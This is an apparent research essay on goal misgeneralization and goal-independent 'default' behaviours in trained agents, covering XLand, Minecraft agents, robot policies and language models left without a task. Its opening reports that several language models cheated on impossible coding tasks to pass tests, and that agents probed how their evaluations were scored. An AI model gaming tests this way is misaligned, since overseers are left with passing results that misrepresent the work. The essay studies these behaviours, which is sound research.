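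Reward can't separate these motivations, so the outcome depends on what a network learns most easily. There are plausible arguments on both sides. Pursuing the score is a single rule that works for every task, but the agent has to infer how each task is scored. An agent can learn separate habits without making that inference, and training can build them one at a time from behaviour that already occurs. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

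The results on impossible programming tasks give some support to each view. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating on the contradictory software tasks into four methods. GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of cases, so they seem to have searched flexibly for whatever would pass. In the Claude models, a single method accounted for more than 79% of cases. Blocking that method worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, so the model evidently didn't always look for another way to pass, as an agent aiming for the score would. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% after a change of wording, which also counts against a fixed aim of passing tests, although an agent that cared about its score might have read the new wording as a hint about the grading.

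Both views are also compatible with a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its researchers concluded that agents in a real incident seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how their evaluation was scored.

A test with an unfamiliar kind of scoring would distinguish the two views better. An experimenter could give a model a type of task that was absent from its training, state a scoring rule that rewards something other than what the user asks for, and make clear that the user's request comes first. A model that pursues scores in general should follow the scoring rule, while a model with separate habits for tests, numbers and formats would be more likely to do what the user asked, because none of those habits would apply.

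## How a shared regularity becomes behaviour that needs no goal

A goal-conditioned agent can receive a different goal in every episode and still act much the same way. We can see how much the goal matters in a situation by comparing what the agent does under one goal with what it does on average across goals.

### The average over goals

An agent's default policy is its average behaviour over goals in a given situation. If P(g | s) is the probability that the goal is g when the agent is in situation s, the default policy is

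π₀(a | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) · π(a | s, g).

An agent's default policy is the best prediction of its next action for someone who can see the situation but not the goal. Suppose a kitchen robot has four equally likely goals, three of which lead it to the sink and one to the fridge. Its default policy at the kitchen door is to go to the sink with 75% probability and to the fridge with 25%.

The usual measure of how far the agent departs from its default under a goal g is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

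D_g(s) = Σ_a π(a | s, g) · log₂( π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) ).

It is 0 if the agent acts under g exactly as it does on average. In the kitchen, it is log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits, under each sink goal and log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, under the fridge goal. The average over the four goals is 0.81 bits.

In general, the average divergence is

Σ_g P(g | s) · D_g(s) = Σ_g Σ_a P(g | s) · π(a | s, g) · log₂( π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) ).

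Here P(g | s) · π(a | s, g) is the probability that the goal is g and the agent takes action a, and π₀(a | s) is the probability of a averaged over goals. The right-hand side is therefore the mutual information between action and goal in situation s, which is the average number of bits an observer learns about the goal by seeing the action.

The table shows the result for four equally likely goals when the agent always makes the same choice under the same goal.

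| What the four goals call for | Default policy | Information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four different actions | 25% each | 2 bits |
| Two actions, for two goals each | 50% and 50% | 1 bit |
| One action for three goals, another for the fourth | 75% and 25% | 0.81 bits |
| The same action for all four | 100% | 0 bits |

The number of goals has little effect on how much the action depends on the goal. If 90% of the goals require one action and the other 10% require another, the action carries about 0.47 bits of information about the goal, whether there are ten goals or a billion.

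An action can carry no information about the goal without being a shortcut. If every training task requires a tool from the shed, an agent that goes there out of habit and one that first consults its goal will both go to the shed, so for both agents that action carries 0 bits of information about the goal.

The default policy is useful only where most goals call for the same action. If half the goals require a left turn at a fork and half require a right turn, the default policy averages them and turns at random, which suits none of them.

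### Training a network with the goal hidden

In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained a default policy as a separate network. It learned to predict the actions of an agent that was learning at the same time, but without some of the agent's information, such as the target's location. The best such a network can do is predict the agent's average behaviour over whatever it can't see.

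At each step, the agent received its reward minus a penalty equal to α times its divergence from the default policy π₀. If the default network has learned the exact average, this penalty is on average α times the information that the action carries about the hidden goal. If any other goal-free policy q were the default, the average divergence would be larger, because it would equal that information plus the divergence of π₀ from q. Galashov and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as limiting how much goal information flows into the agent's actions.

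Such a penalty can turn a useful step into a fixed habit. Suppose again that fetching a tool takes 1 step and saves 10 in 60% of tasks. Fetching it only when needed saves 0.4 steps per task compared with always fetching it, but the choice then carries 0.97 bits about the goal. If the penalty exceeds 0.41 steps per bit, always fetching is better. An agent that can also fetch the tool in some of the tasks that don't need it has better options between these two, so it always fetches only once the penalty reaches about 0.76 steps per bit.

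In one set of experiments, the agents controlled a simulated jumping ball, a four-legged walker or a humanoid with 21 actuators. The tasks included walking to targets, pushing a box to a target and collecting apples in a maze. In most tasks, the most helpful default network received only the body's own readings, such as joint angles, so it could learn how to walk but not where to go.

The penalty considerably sped up learning for the two more complex bodies when the agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal. It made little or no difference for the ball, or in tasks with frequent rewards. A default network given all the agent's inputs was less useful because it could copy the agent.

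Galashov and colleagues plotted the divergence over time for a four-legged walker that had to reach one target after another. The divergence was low between targets, where walking is much the same whatever the target, and rose sharply near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn. The plot covers a single run, but it shows how an agent can need its goal only at certain moments.

The learned default also transferred to other tasks. A default network trained on a target-reaching task sped up learning when the walker later had to push a box to one target and then go to another. One trained on a different box-pushing task helped more. Behaviour that many tasks share can therefore be learned once and reused, so a learning algorithm can benefit from building on it.

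A second set of experiments used DMLab-30, a collection of 30 first-person tasks ranging from maze navigation to laser tag. The agent chose among 648 combinations of movements. In the most extreme version, the default network received no input, so it could only learn how often the agent made each movement overall. This default moved forward with 70% probability and backward with 10%. Even so, it led to better agents than the usual method, which in effect uses a default that picks every movement equally often.

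The same network also favoured turning right. Galashov and colleagues point out that always turning the same way at junctions keeps an agent from walking in circles. Turning left would have done just as well, so training can produce a habit whose details no goal requires. But this default averaged over situations as well as tasks, so it is weaker evidence about goals than the walker's default.

These experiments show that a network can extract shared behaviour when its designers hide the goal from it and penalise the agent for departing from that behaviour. An ordinary goal-conditioned network is trained without a separate default network or this penalty. Averaging its policy over goals still gives a default policy, but the network may compute every action afresh from the situation and the goal.

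### Why a shared feature gets most of the credit

Ordinary training could still build up the behaviour that an agent's goals have in common, because every goal reinforces it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when a feature recurs in an agent's training.

Their agents learned to reach an object in eight-by-eight mazes. The object, which had one of three colours and one of four shapes, stayed the same throughout each stage of training. Twelve agents each trained on one object, and copies of them went on to a second stage with a red or black object, making 108 agents in all. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included a colour or shapes that were new to the agent.

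Training never required these agents to choose between two objects, so it gave them no reason to choose consistently. Even so, their preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

When the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage. They valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. After the second stage, the agents also still valued the first object's features somewhat, even when the second object lacked them.

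Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until they add up to a fixed level. The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the agent confusing some features. Without these complications, and with the level set at 4, the model gives the following values.

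| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red ring starts the second stage with a value of 2 because it is red. Only 2 points are missing, so red and ring gain 1 each. The shared feature, red, grows stronger and leaves less for the new feature, ring, to account for.

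The same rule suggests that adding goals would make an agent rely more on what the goals share, although the experiments stopped at two stages. Suppose an agent trains on n red objects of different shapes, all mixed together. The model then gives red a value of 4n/(n + 1) and each shape a value of 4/(n + 1). With two shapes, red gets about 2.7 and each shape about 1.3. With 100 shapes, red gets about 3.96 and each shape about 0.04, because every episode strengthens red but only one in a hundred strengthens any particular shape.

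This calculation leaves out competition between goals. If a maze contains a red ring and a red cross and only the ring earns reward, colour no longer helps the agent choose between them, and training has to raise the value of the ring above that of the cross. Goals in XLand constantly conflict in this way. The shared feature should therefore come to control only the behaviour that the goals share, such as approaching objects.

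The model's success makes it plausible that something like this happens in larger agents, but the experiments didn't test any. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the preferences almost as well as the full one, so the order seems to matter less than which features the agent trained on. Most importantly, the agents had no goal input, only a picture of the maze. An agent with a goal input could learn to value rings when the goal mentions rings, which would leave less for red to explain.

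### How XLand's training might favour a default

Several features of XLand's training could have strengthened such shared behaviour in agents that did receive a goal. This is an interpretation, because Stooke and colleagues designed these features for other purposes and did not present them as sources of a default policy.

The network's memory module processes what the agent sees without access to the goal. Its summary of the scene has to serve every goal, so training should favour information that is useful under most of them. If the module learns to track nearby objects and other players under every goal, later parts of the network can easily learn habits that rely on that information. But the network receives the goal before it chooses an action, so the memory module cannot produce a default behaviour by itself.

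This module still gets some indirect information about the goal, because what the agent sees depends on what it has just done. An agent that has followed a purple sphere for ten seconds probably has a goal that involves the sphere. Some of the behaviour that seems to need no goal could therefore be the agent continuing what it was already doing. In the test where the goal changed during an episode, the agents took up the new goal without difficulty, which suggests that this effect is weak, at least for simple goals.

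The early rewards offer a more direct route to behaviour that needs no goal. The first two generations of agents earned points for switching their goals between true and false, so they had a reason to change something under every goal. Which object to move depends on the goal, but approaching and handling objects helps with a great many goals. The same actions were therefore useful under more goals, so an agent could earn points with actions that carried less information about its goal.

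The ordinary reward in the later generations discouraged agents from disturbing a goal that was already satisfied, but the task filter gave them less practice at leaving things alone.

Each new generation also began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, a method called distillation. The new agent learns to match the old agent's probabilities for each action, so it copies habits that have no effect on the score as faithfully as those that do. Suppose an agent picks up an irrelevant object in 30% of episodes without lowering its reward. An agent trained only on reward might never develop this habit, but one that imitates the first agent will pick up the object about as often. Later training on reward would not discourage the habit, so it could persist from the first generation to the fifth.

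Distillation should preserve the effect of the goal as well as it preserves the default, provided that the new agent receives the same goals and imitates its teacher for long enough. It would favour the default only if imitation stopped early, because a learner can match most of its teacher's actions by copying the teacher's average behaviour before it learns the exceptions. The new agent would then begin its own training closer to the default than its teacher was.

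An experimenter could check the effect of imitation by training one generation with it and another without, then comparing how much information each generation's actions carry about the goal.

### Minecraft agents that ignored their instructions

Agents that play the video game Minecraft offer more direct evidence of a default behaviour that competes with the goal. This behaviour is easy to trace because the agents had it before they had any goal input.

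*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) started from VPT, a model that had learned to predict players' keypresses and mouse movements from 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. The players had goals, but VPT, much like the default networks of Galashov and colleagues, never received them. It therefore learned what players do next on average, given what they have just been doing.

The researchers made STEVE-1, which follows instructions, by training this model further on about a month of recorded play. They picked a later moment in each recording and used the short clip that ended there as the goal for the actions leading up to it. If a player had just chopped down a tree, the preceding actions became an example of how to do that. A second model converted written instructions such as "get dirt" into the same format as the clips.

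The trained agent often failed to follow its instruction and instead did what VPT does by default, which Lifshitz and colleagues describe as running around and exploring. VPT's developers had observed the same thing when they gave their model text instructions.

They corrected for this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. During training, they had left out the goal 10% of the time, so the same network could also predict actions without a goal. Before choosing an action, a network gives each possible action a score called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Lifshitz and colleagues computed these scores both with and without the goal and combined them:

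logits = (1 + λ) · f(s, g) − λ · f(s).

Here f(s, g) stands for the scores with the goal, f(s) for the scores without it, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because probabilities depend exponentially on the logits, the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

π(a | s, g) · ( π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) )^λ,

where π₀ is the network's goal-free policy. The ratio in brackets is the same one that appears in the divergence. Guidance makes an action more likely if the goal has made it more likely than usual.

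Suppose an agent runs 90% of the time and digs 10% of the time when it has no goal, and the instruction "get dirt" raises digging to 40%. With λ = 1, running gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and digging gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6, so the agent digs 80% of the time. With λ = 2, it digs 96% of the time.

With the best settings, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without guidance. Performance peaked when λ was between 5 and 7 and fell at higher values. These gains show that the goal was already affecting the network's scores before guidance was applied. If it had not been, the ratio would have been 1 for every action and guidance would have changed nothing. The agent's default had been outweighing the goal's influence, which was strong enough to be useful once amplified.

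*MineDreamer* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula in an agent that regularly generates a picture of the next step towards its goal. With λ = 6, the agent collected 32 times as many seeds, 7.3 times as much dirt and 5 times as much wood as without guidance, but travelled only twice as far. This fits the description of the default, because an agent that already runs around needs less correction when told to explore. The averages come from ten runs per task. The agent also reuses parts of STEVE-1, so this is not an independent confirmation.

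Tasks that require departing from the default also seem to take more training, which supports the same conclusion. STEVE-1's travel distance stopped improving much after 20 million frames, while its collection of wood and dirt only began to rise after 60 million. However, chopping down a tree is also harder than running, and seed collection levelled off early too, although it was still far from perfect.

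Part of the trouble was that the instruction did not convey the goal clearly. STEVE-1 collected about 9 blocks of dirt when told to "get dirt" and about 27 when the instruction phrased the request in several different ways. A weak goal signal and a strong default behaviour can produce the same failure, and stronger wording or guidance can help with either.

The agent picked up its habits from the average player and from one particular goal before it learned to take instructions, so these results don't show that training on many goals creates a default. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to VPT's long training by imitation without instructions. They add that STEVE-1 was built from a version of VPT that had undergone reinforcement learning for the single goal of obtaining diamonds. That version heads for trees early on because it needs wood to make the tools for mining diamonds.

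Training the agent to follow instructions by imitation may also have helped the default survive. The agent learned to predict a recorded player's next movement, many times per second. Most of these movements follow from the previous ones whatever the player's goal is, so ignoring the goal would have made most predictions only slightly worse. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent that kept running when its goal was to get dirt would have lost nearly all its reward.

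In agents such as XLand's, too, a goal-conditioned network can hold both a default behaviour and a response to its goal, and the default can override the response. Such an agent could acquire its default from its training goals rather than from human players. Guidance would be of little use against a regularity that held under all of those goals, because an agent that picks up objects equally often with and without its goal leaves no difference for guidance to amplify.

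### Robots and scenes that give the task away

Some robot designers build in a default on purpose. In *Habilis-β*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a model of the same name that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first trained it on play data, recordings of people steering a robot freely with no set task. This stage used no language and was meant to teach general skills such as grasping and correcting a bad grip. They then trained it on demonstrations of particular tasks, sometimes replacing the instruction with a blank.

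This allowed them to use guidance in the form

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀),

where v₁ is the model's prediction with the instruction and v₀ its prediction without it. With w = 1 + λ, this is the formula used in Minecraft, although it applies here to continuous movements instead of scores for separate actions. Strong guidance made the robot follow instructions more actively but could also make its movements too aggressive. Kang and colleagues found that the best strength varied between tasks and that the robot sometimes did best with no guidance at all. They give no figures that isolate the effect.

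The results suggest that shared skills are valuable. Another robot model, π0.5, succeeded in 48% of attempts at three simulated tasks after ordinary training, and in 69% after training on play data and on recordings of people repeating a task many times without a break. In a packing task with a real robot, its success rate rose from 20% to 68%. Because the play data and the recordings were used together, the play data may account for only part of the gain.

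The simulated tasks also illustrate a problem with measuring defaults. The robot empties a small bin into a large one in one task, places a pair of shoes in another, and stacks three bowls in a third. Because each task uses different objects, a robot that sees three bowls hardly needs the instruction. Its actions could be nearly identical with and without the instruction, and the information they carried about the goal would then be close to 0.

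The zero in the table of four goals arose because several goals were possible in the same situation and all called for the same action. This zero arises because only one goal ever occurs in the situation, so P(g | s) is 1 for that goal and the default policy is the right way to carry it out. A model could stack bowls whenever it sees bowls and never learn what the instruction means. Guidance would have little to amplify in either case. This may be one reason why guidance sometimes did not help Habilis-β, though Kang and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of learning a good instruction-free policy from the limited robot data available.

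As in the kitchen where the light revealed the task, the fix is to vary the instruction within the same scene, for example by putting shoes and bowls on the same table. But closing the gripper around an object before lifting it is right whether the robot has to place the shoes or stack the bowls, so that habit would remain. Testing whether the robot can do without it would require an instruction such as "push the bowls aside without gripping them".

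## When the default shows, and whether it is a drive

A default that earns full reward in training can only be noticed under conditions that training left out. For example, a robot that always closes its gripper before moving an object appears to follow instructions until someone asks it to push some bowls aside without gripping them.

### Four conditions

The table describes four such conditions for a household robot that fetched a tool from the shed in every training task, because every task needed it.

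| Condition | Example | Prediction if fetching is a default |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is of an unfamiliar kind | "Make the room feel calm" | The robot fetches the tool and then does little that relates to the request |
| The goal is missing | The instruction is blank | The robot fetches the tool anyway |
| The goal forbids the behaviour | "Wait by the door" | The robot goes to the shed and loses reward while it is away |
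| The world breaks the regularity | The tool already lies on the workbench | The robot goes to the shed anyway, whatever its goal |

The robot could also mistake an unfamiliar goal for a familiar one. The divergence D_g(s), which measures how far the robot departs from its average behaviour over goals, helps to distinguish this mistake from the default. If the default has taken over, the divergence is close to 0. If the robot has interpreted "make the room feel calm" as "tidy the room", it acts as it usually does when told to tidy, so the divergence is as large as it is under that goal.

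How to interpret an agent's behaviour with a blank goal depends on whether it was trained with blank goals. The Minecraft agent STEVE-1 was trained without a goal 10% of the time, so its behaviour with a blank goal was close to an average over goals. For a network without such training, a blank goal is an unfamiliar input, and the network's response need not resemble its average behaviour.

The clearest evidence of a default comes from goals that forbid the behaviour, because the agent then loses reward by following the default. These lapses should be most common in situations where nearly all training goals called for the behaviour.

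If a default depends on a regularity in the world, it should persist under every goal once the world changes. Checking this requires varying the goal in the altered world. The keys-and-chests experiment did not do this, and the published descriptions of the chasm tests don't mention it.

### Fallback behaviour in XLand

Stooke and colleagues describe two episodes in which an XLand agent seems to have fallen back on a generally useful behaviour because it couldn't see how to reach its goal.

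In one episode, no ramp led up to the purple pyramid, and the agent threw objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or that it may have learned a rule of thumb to stir up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. When the agent had frozen the slab in place and could see the pyramid ahead, the critic's estimate of future reward rose rapidly. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution.

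In the other episode, the agent was in a large open room with three cubes within reach. Its goal was

near(black cube, purple cube) and near(yellow cube, purple cube) and not near(black cube, yellow cube).

A row with the purple cube in the middle satisfies the goal if the outer cubes are far enough apart. The agent began by bringing all three cubes together. About 10 seconds in, it looked over the scene. The black and yellow cubes were too close together, and it started to move them. It kept moving the cubes around until, after about 50 seconds, they happened to satisfy the goal. It looked them over again and left them where they were.

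Stooke and colleagues suggest that this could be a general fallback. When the agent can't work out a solution, it plays with the objects and checks by eye whether it has succeeded, since it never sees its reward.

Both episodes ended in success, so they show a default serving the stated goal rather than replacing it. The agent stopped throwing things when it had a way up, and it stopped reshuffling when the cubes were in place. When the reshuffling stopped, about 70 seconds of the two-minute episode remained, or roughly 525 steps of reward, which more shuffling could have lost. However, the critic's estimate still did not look like that of an agent expecting success, so it isn't clear that the agent stopped because it recognised the solution.

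Stooke and colleagues chose these episodes as case studies and don't say how often similar behaviour failed. The cube puzzle doesn't fit neatly into any of the four conditions, because its goal combined familiar relations and had a solution. A default may therefore also appear when an agent has a clear goal but no plan for reaching it.

### Belief, habit or drive

An agent's useless action has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a mistaken belief, for example that it will need a particular tool. It may have a fixed habit, a rule that triggers the behaviour in certain situations regardless of the consequences. Or it may have a default drive, a goal-invariant shortcut that works like an aim, so the agent pursues it flexibly and gives up some progress on its stated goal for it.

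Three tests help to tell these apart. The experimenter can correct the belief, for example by letting the robot find that the tool fits nothing in the house. They can block the usual route by locking the shed door and leaving a window open. Or they can make the behaviour interfere more with the stated goal by moving the shed further away, so that fetching the tool takes more of the time in which the robot could earn reward.

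| Test | Mistaken belief | Fixed habit | Default drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the belief | Stops fetching | Continues | Continues |
| Block the usual route | Tries the window | Keeps trying the door, or gives up | Tries the window |
| Raise the price | Stops when the price exceeds the expected benefit | Continues at any price | Stops when the price exceeds the strength of the drive |

The price test can't separate a belief from a drive by itself. Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the tool will save 10 steps. It will fetch the tool if the trip takes fewer than 6 steps. Now suppose another robot knows that the tool is useless but acts as though it were maximising

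J_g + w · K,

where J_g is its reward for the stated goal, K is 1 if it has the tool and 0 otherwise, and w is the strength of the drive. If each step away costs 1 unit of reward and w is 6, this robot also fetches the tool whenever the trip takes fewer than 6 steps. The difference appears only after the experimenter corrects the belief. The first robot then stops fetching the tool, while the second continues, and the distance at which it gives up measures w.

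The belief test can misclassify a belief as a habit, because an ideal Bayesian agent never gives up a belief that held in every training task. A habit can also be more complicated than the table assumes. For example, a rule such as "fetch the tool if the shed is in view" would appear to respond to the effort of fetching the tool, but only because a distant shed is out of view.

Consistent preferences are not enough to establish a drive either. Brown and Young's maze agents chose fairly consistently between objects, but a simple rule that adds up the values of an object's features predicted most of their choices.

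### Applying the tests to the known cases

The keys-and-chests agent collected surplus keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a memorised sequence of moves. This is a little like passing the blocking test, but a simple rule such as "go to the nearest key" would also work in a new maze if the agent could find its way around.

The belief test is hard to run on this agent. Langosco and colleagues used a network without memory, which chose each action from the current picture alone, so it could not learn during an episode that spare keys open nothing. An experimenter would need to train a version with memory and let it end up with keys it couldn't use.

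The agent sometimes left chests closed to chase the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This looks more like a habit than a drive, because the agent gained no keys this way and didn't turn to anything else. A proper test of how much the agent would give up for a key would place a surplus key at various distances from its path to the last chest and record how far it went to get the key. Langosco and colleagues report no such test, and they note that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour just as well as the ones they propose.

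A mistaken belief is the most natural explanation for the agent entering the chasm, and a drive to fall into holes is very unlikely. XLand agents have a memory that lasts through the episode, so a researcher could let an agent fall into a pit, leave it there for a while, and then return it to the edge. An agent that had merely expected to climb out should now be more careful. If it walked straight in again, it might have a habit of heading towards its target, hold a belief too firm for one experience to change, or be unable to recognise the pit. The safe detour suggested earlier would test whether the agent enters the pit even when that means giving up a target it could reach. Stooke and colleagues report neither test.

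All three explanations fit the throwing in XLand. The agent may have assumed that every target is reachable, had a habit of throwing things when stuck, or had a drive to change its surroundings. The designers could test for a drive by removing every loose object within reach. An agent with such a drive should then try to change its surroundings in another way, such as by pushing the other player around.

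To test whether the agent would give up reward to reach objects, researchers could give it the goal on(me, orange floor), start it on that floor, and scatter objects at different distances beyond the edge. The agent would lose 1 unit of reward for each step it spent off the floor. If it left for objects 5 steps away but not for those 50 steps away, it would be weighing its goal against something else. Nobody seems to have run these tests on XLand agents. The cube episode is some evidence against a strong drive, since the agent left the cubes alone once they were in place.

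### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues use a more formal way of asking whether behaviour is directed at a goal, which they adapted from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Under one explanation, the behaviour comes from an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. Under the other, it comes from a "device" d that follows a mechanical rule. The probabilities of the trajectory are

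p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η gives the prior probability of each reward function or rule. In this framework, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation is on average the more probable one but the policy earns little of the intended reward.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely. A device could observe only what was directly ahead of it (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal), and its rule assigned one move to each of these observations. Both explanations allowed for some random moves.

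Suppose something walks ten squares to the right along an open row. A device has only four possible responses to an empty square, so a quarter of all devices would walk this way. An agent would do so only if its goal was one of a few squares among several hundred, so the device explanation is more probable. But if the path turns several times in open space, the device explanation fails, because a device that sees an empty square always makes the same move, apart from the random ones. A goal up and to the right can still explain the path.

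Langosco and colleagues scripted four kinds of trajectories to represent different outcomes of training. In the table, a lower score means the explanation makes the trajectory more probable.

| Scripted behaviour | Agent score, −log p_agt | Device score, −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to a goal that stays in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
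| Takes the shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random for up to 50 steps unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly distinguished misdirected competence from a loss of skill. If the scores are natural logarithms, the difference of 15.9 means that the agent explanation made the trajectories to the old position about 8 million times as probable. However, the researchers wrote these trajectories as clear examples, and a trained network's behaviour may be less clear-cut.

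The method also classifies behavior differently from the belief, habit and drive tests. "Always go to the top right corner" could be a habit, but the method counts it as an agent because no rule about the square directly ahead can produce it. With a larger set of device rules, the same path might count as a device.

To look for a default drive, a researcher could instead compare an agent that maximises J_g with one that maximises J_g + w · K, and see which value of w best explains the behaviour. The trajectories would need to include situations where the default reduces reward, since otherwise both agents would act alike. Langosco and colleagues warn that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. The framework also doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents, which would be a problem in XLand.

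### Looking for goals inside a network

Another approach is to look for a goal in the network's internal activity. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and it earns reward for a series of achievements. It is a transformer that can draw on past observations. It has about 5 million weights and trained for 1 billion steps.

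The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict from the network's activations which intermediate goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but probes that received only the raw observation did just as well, because the surroundings and the inventory often make the best next step obvious. The researchers then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to try to redirect it, but this did not make it pursue other goals.

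The probe result is weak evidence that the agent has no internal goals. If the observation already reveals the next step, a probe on the activations can hardly predict that step better, even if the agent represents a goal. The failure to redirect the agent is stronger evidence, but only against goals that the network represents in this linear way.

Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for it to match the retrained copy's performance under the new reward.

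*Searching for Goals* interprets this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, rather than long-term reasoning that could serve any goal. The transplanted weights might strengthen an immediate association, such as between seeing a cow and attacking it. If the agent had a general planner with a replaceable goal, the different rewards should have changed the same set of weights. The weight results therefore support the habit explanation for this agent, but the post calls them inconclusive, and other agents may work differently. The post cites research on a maze agent whose behaviour changed when researchers altered an internal feature associated with its goal, and on another agent that plans many steps ahead.

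The Craftax agent received no goal as an input. With a goal-conditioned agent, researchers could show the network the same scene under many different goals, so that a probe could not decode the goal from the scene alone. If the network's activity just before the agent picked up an object was the same under every goal, this would point to a default, but it would not show whether it was a habit or a drive.

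### Language models without a task

Language models can be tested directly without a goal. But a language model always receives some text, so its behaviour may reflect a default or just the wording of that text.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) nearly removed the goal. They had 16 open models continue short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the formatting that normally marks a text as a user's request. Each model produced 16,000 texts.

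OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models most often wrote literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models produced religious content in 4.6% of their texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. All the models received the same openings, so the wording can't explain these differences. The pattern also held when Kwon and Zou split the openings at random, although the style of the opening had some effect.

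When the openings were in the usual chat template, the models instead often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. So a chat model's default without a task may be to ask for one. Its most common topics appear when it has neither a task nor the chat format, and both conditions are unusual for a model trained to hold conversations.

These topic preferences are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has a task. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but Kwon and Zou point out that it isn't necessarily worse than other models on legal benchmarks.

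In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents that kept running without a task. He gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model completed three runs of ten cycles, and its notes carried over from one cycle to the next.

GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote code for it and then looked for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did the same and sometimes ran experiments on themselves. Grok 4 behaved differently in each run.

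The models had the same instructions, so the differences between them probably reflect their training, though some settings also differed. Each model's consistency across runs is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the output randomness low, which makes runs more alike. Grok 4 still varied at the lowest setting.

The similarities between the runs could easily come from the instructions, which also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The o3 agent with the ant algorithm first set itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", whose last two words also appear in the prompt. The operator influenced some runs too. For example, the operator told a Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration.

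No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is weak evidence against a general drive to gain resources, because the agents could do little except write notes and send messages.

The influence of the prompt was even clearer in a smaller agent. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, invented its own tasks and solved them by writing code. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. If it did not record a finished task, it set itself the same task again.

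When left to choose its own tasks, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs to test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the frequency of such exercises in the model's training data. That is plausible, but the agent also acts by running code, which is an obvious reason to choose programming tasks. It reliably followed detailed instructions from a user, so its tendency to choose these exercises did not override a clear goal.

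Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, measured the effect of wording more directly. They gave three Claude models three open-ended prompts, 100 times each, and extracted five keywords from every response. The table shows how often "consciousness" was one of them.

| Prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel free to talk about anything | Not in the top ten | 25 | Not in the top ten |
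| Which topic or project would you choose above all others, if you could pick any? | 74 | 80 | Not in the top ten |
| The same question, but "if given complete freedom" | 49 | 79 | Not in the top ten |

When told to talk about anything, Opus 4 chose liminal spaces, such as empty corridors, more often than any other theme, but it often named consciousness when asked what it would most like to discuss. Sonnet 3.7 did not often mention consciousness under any of the three prompts, so the theme depends on the model as well as the wording. Each model seems to have several defaults, and the prompt helps determine which one appears.

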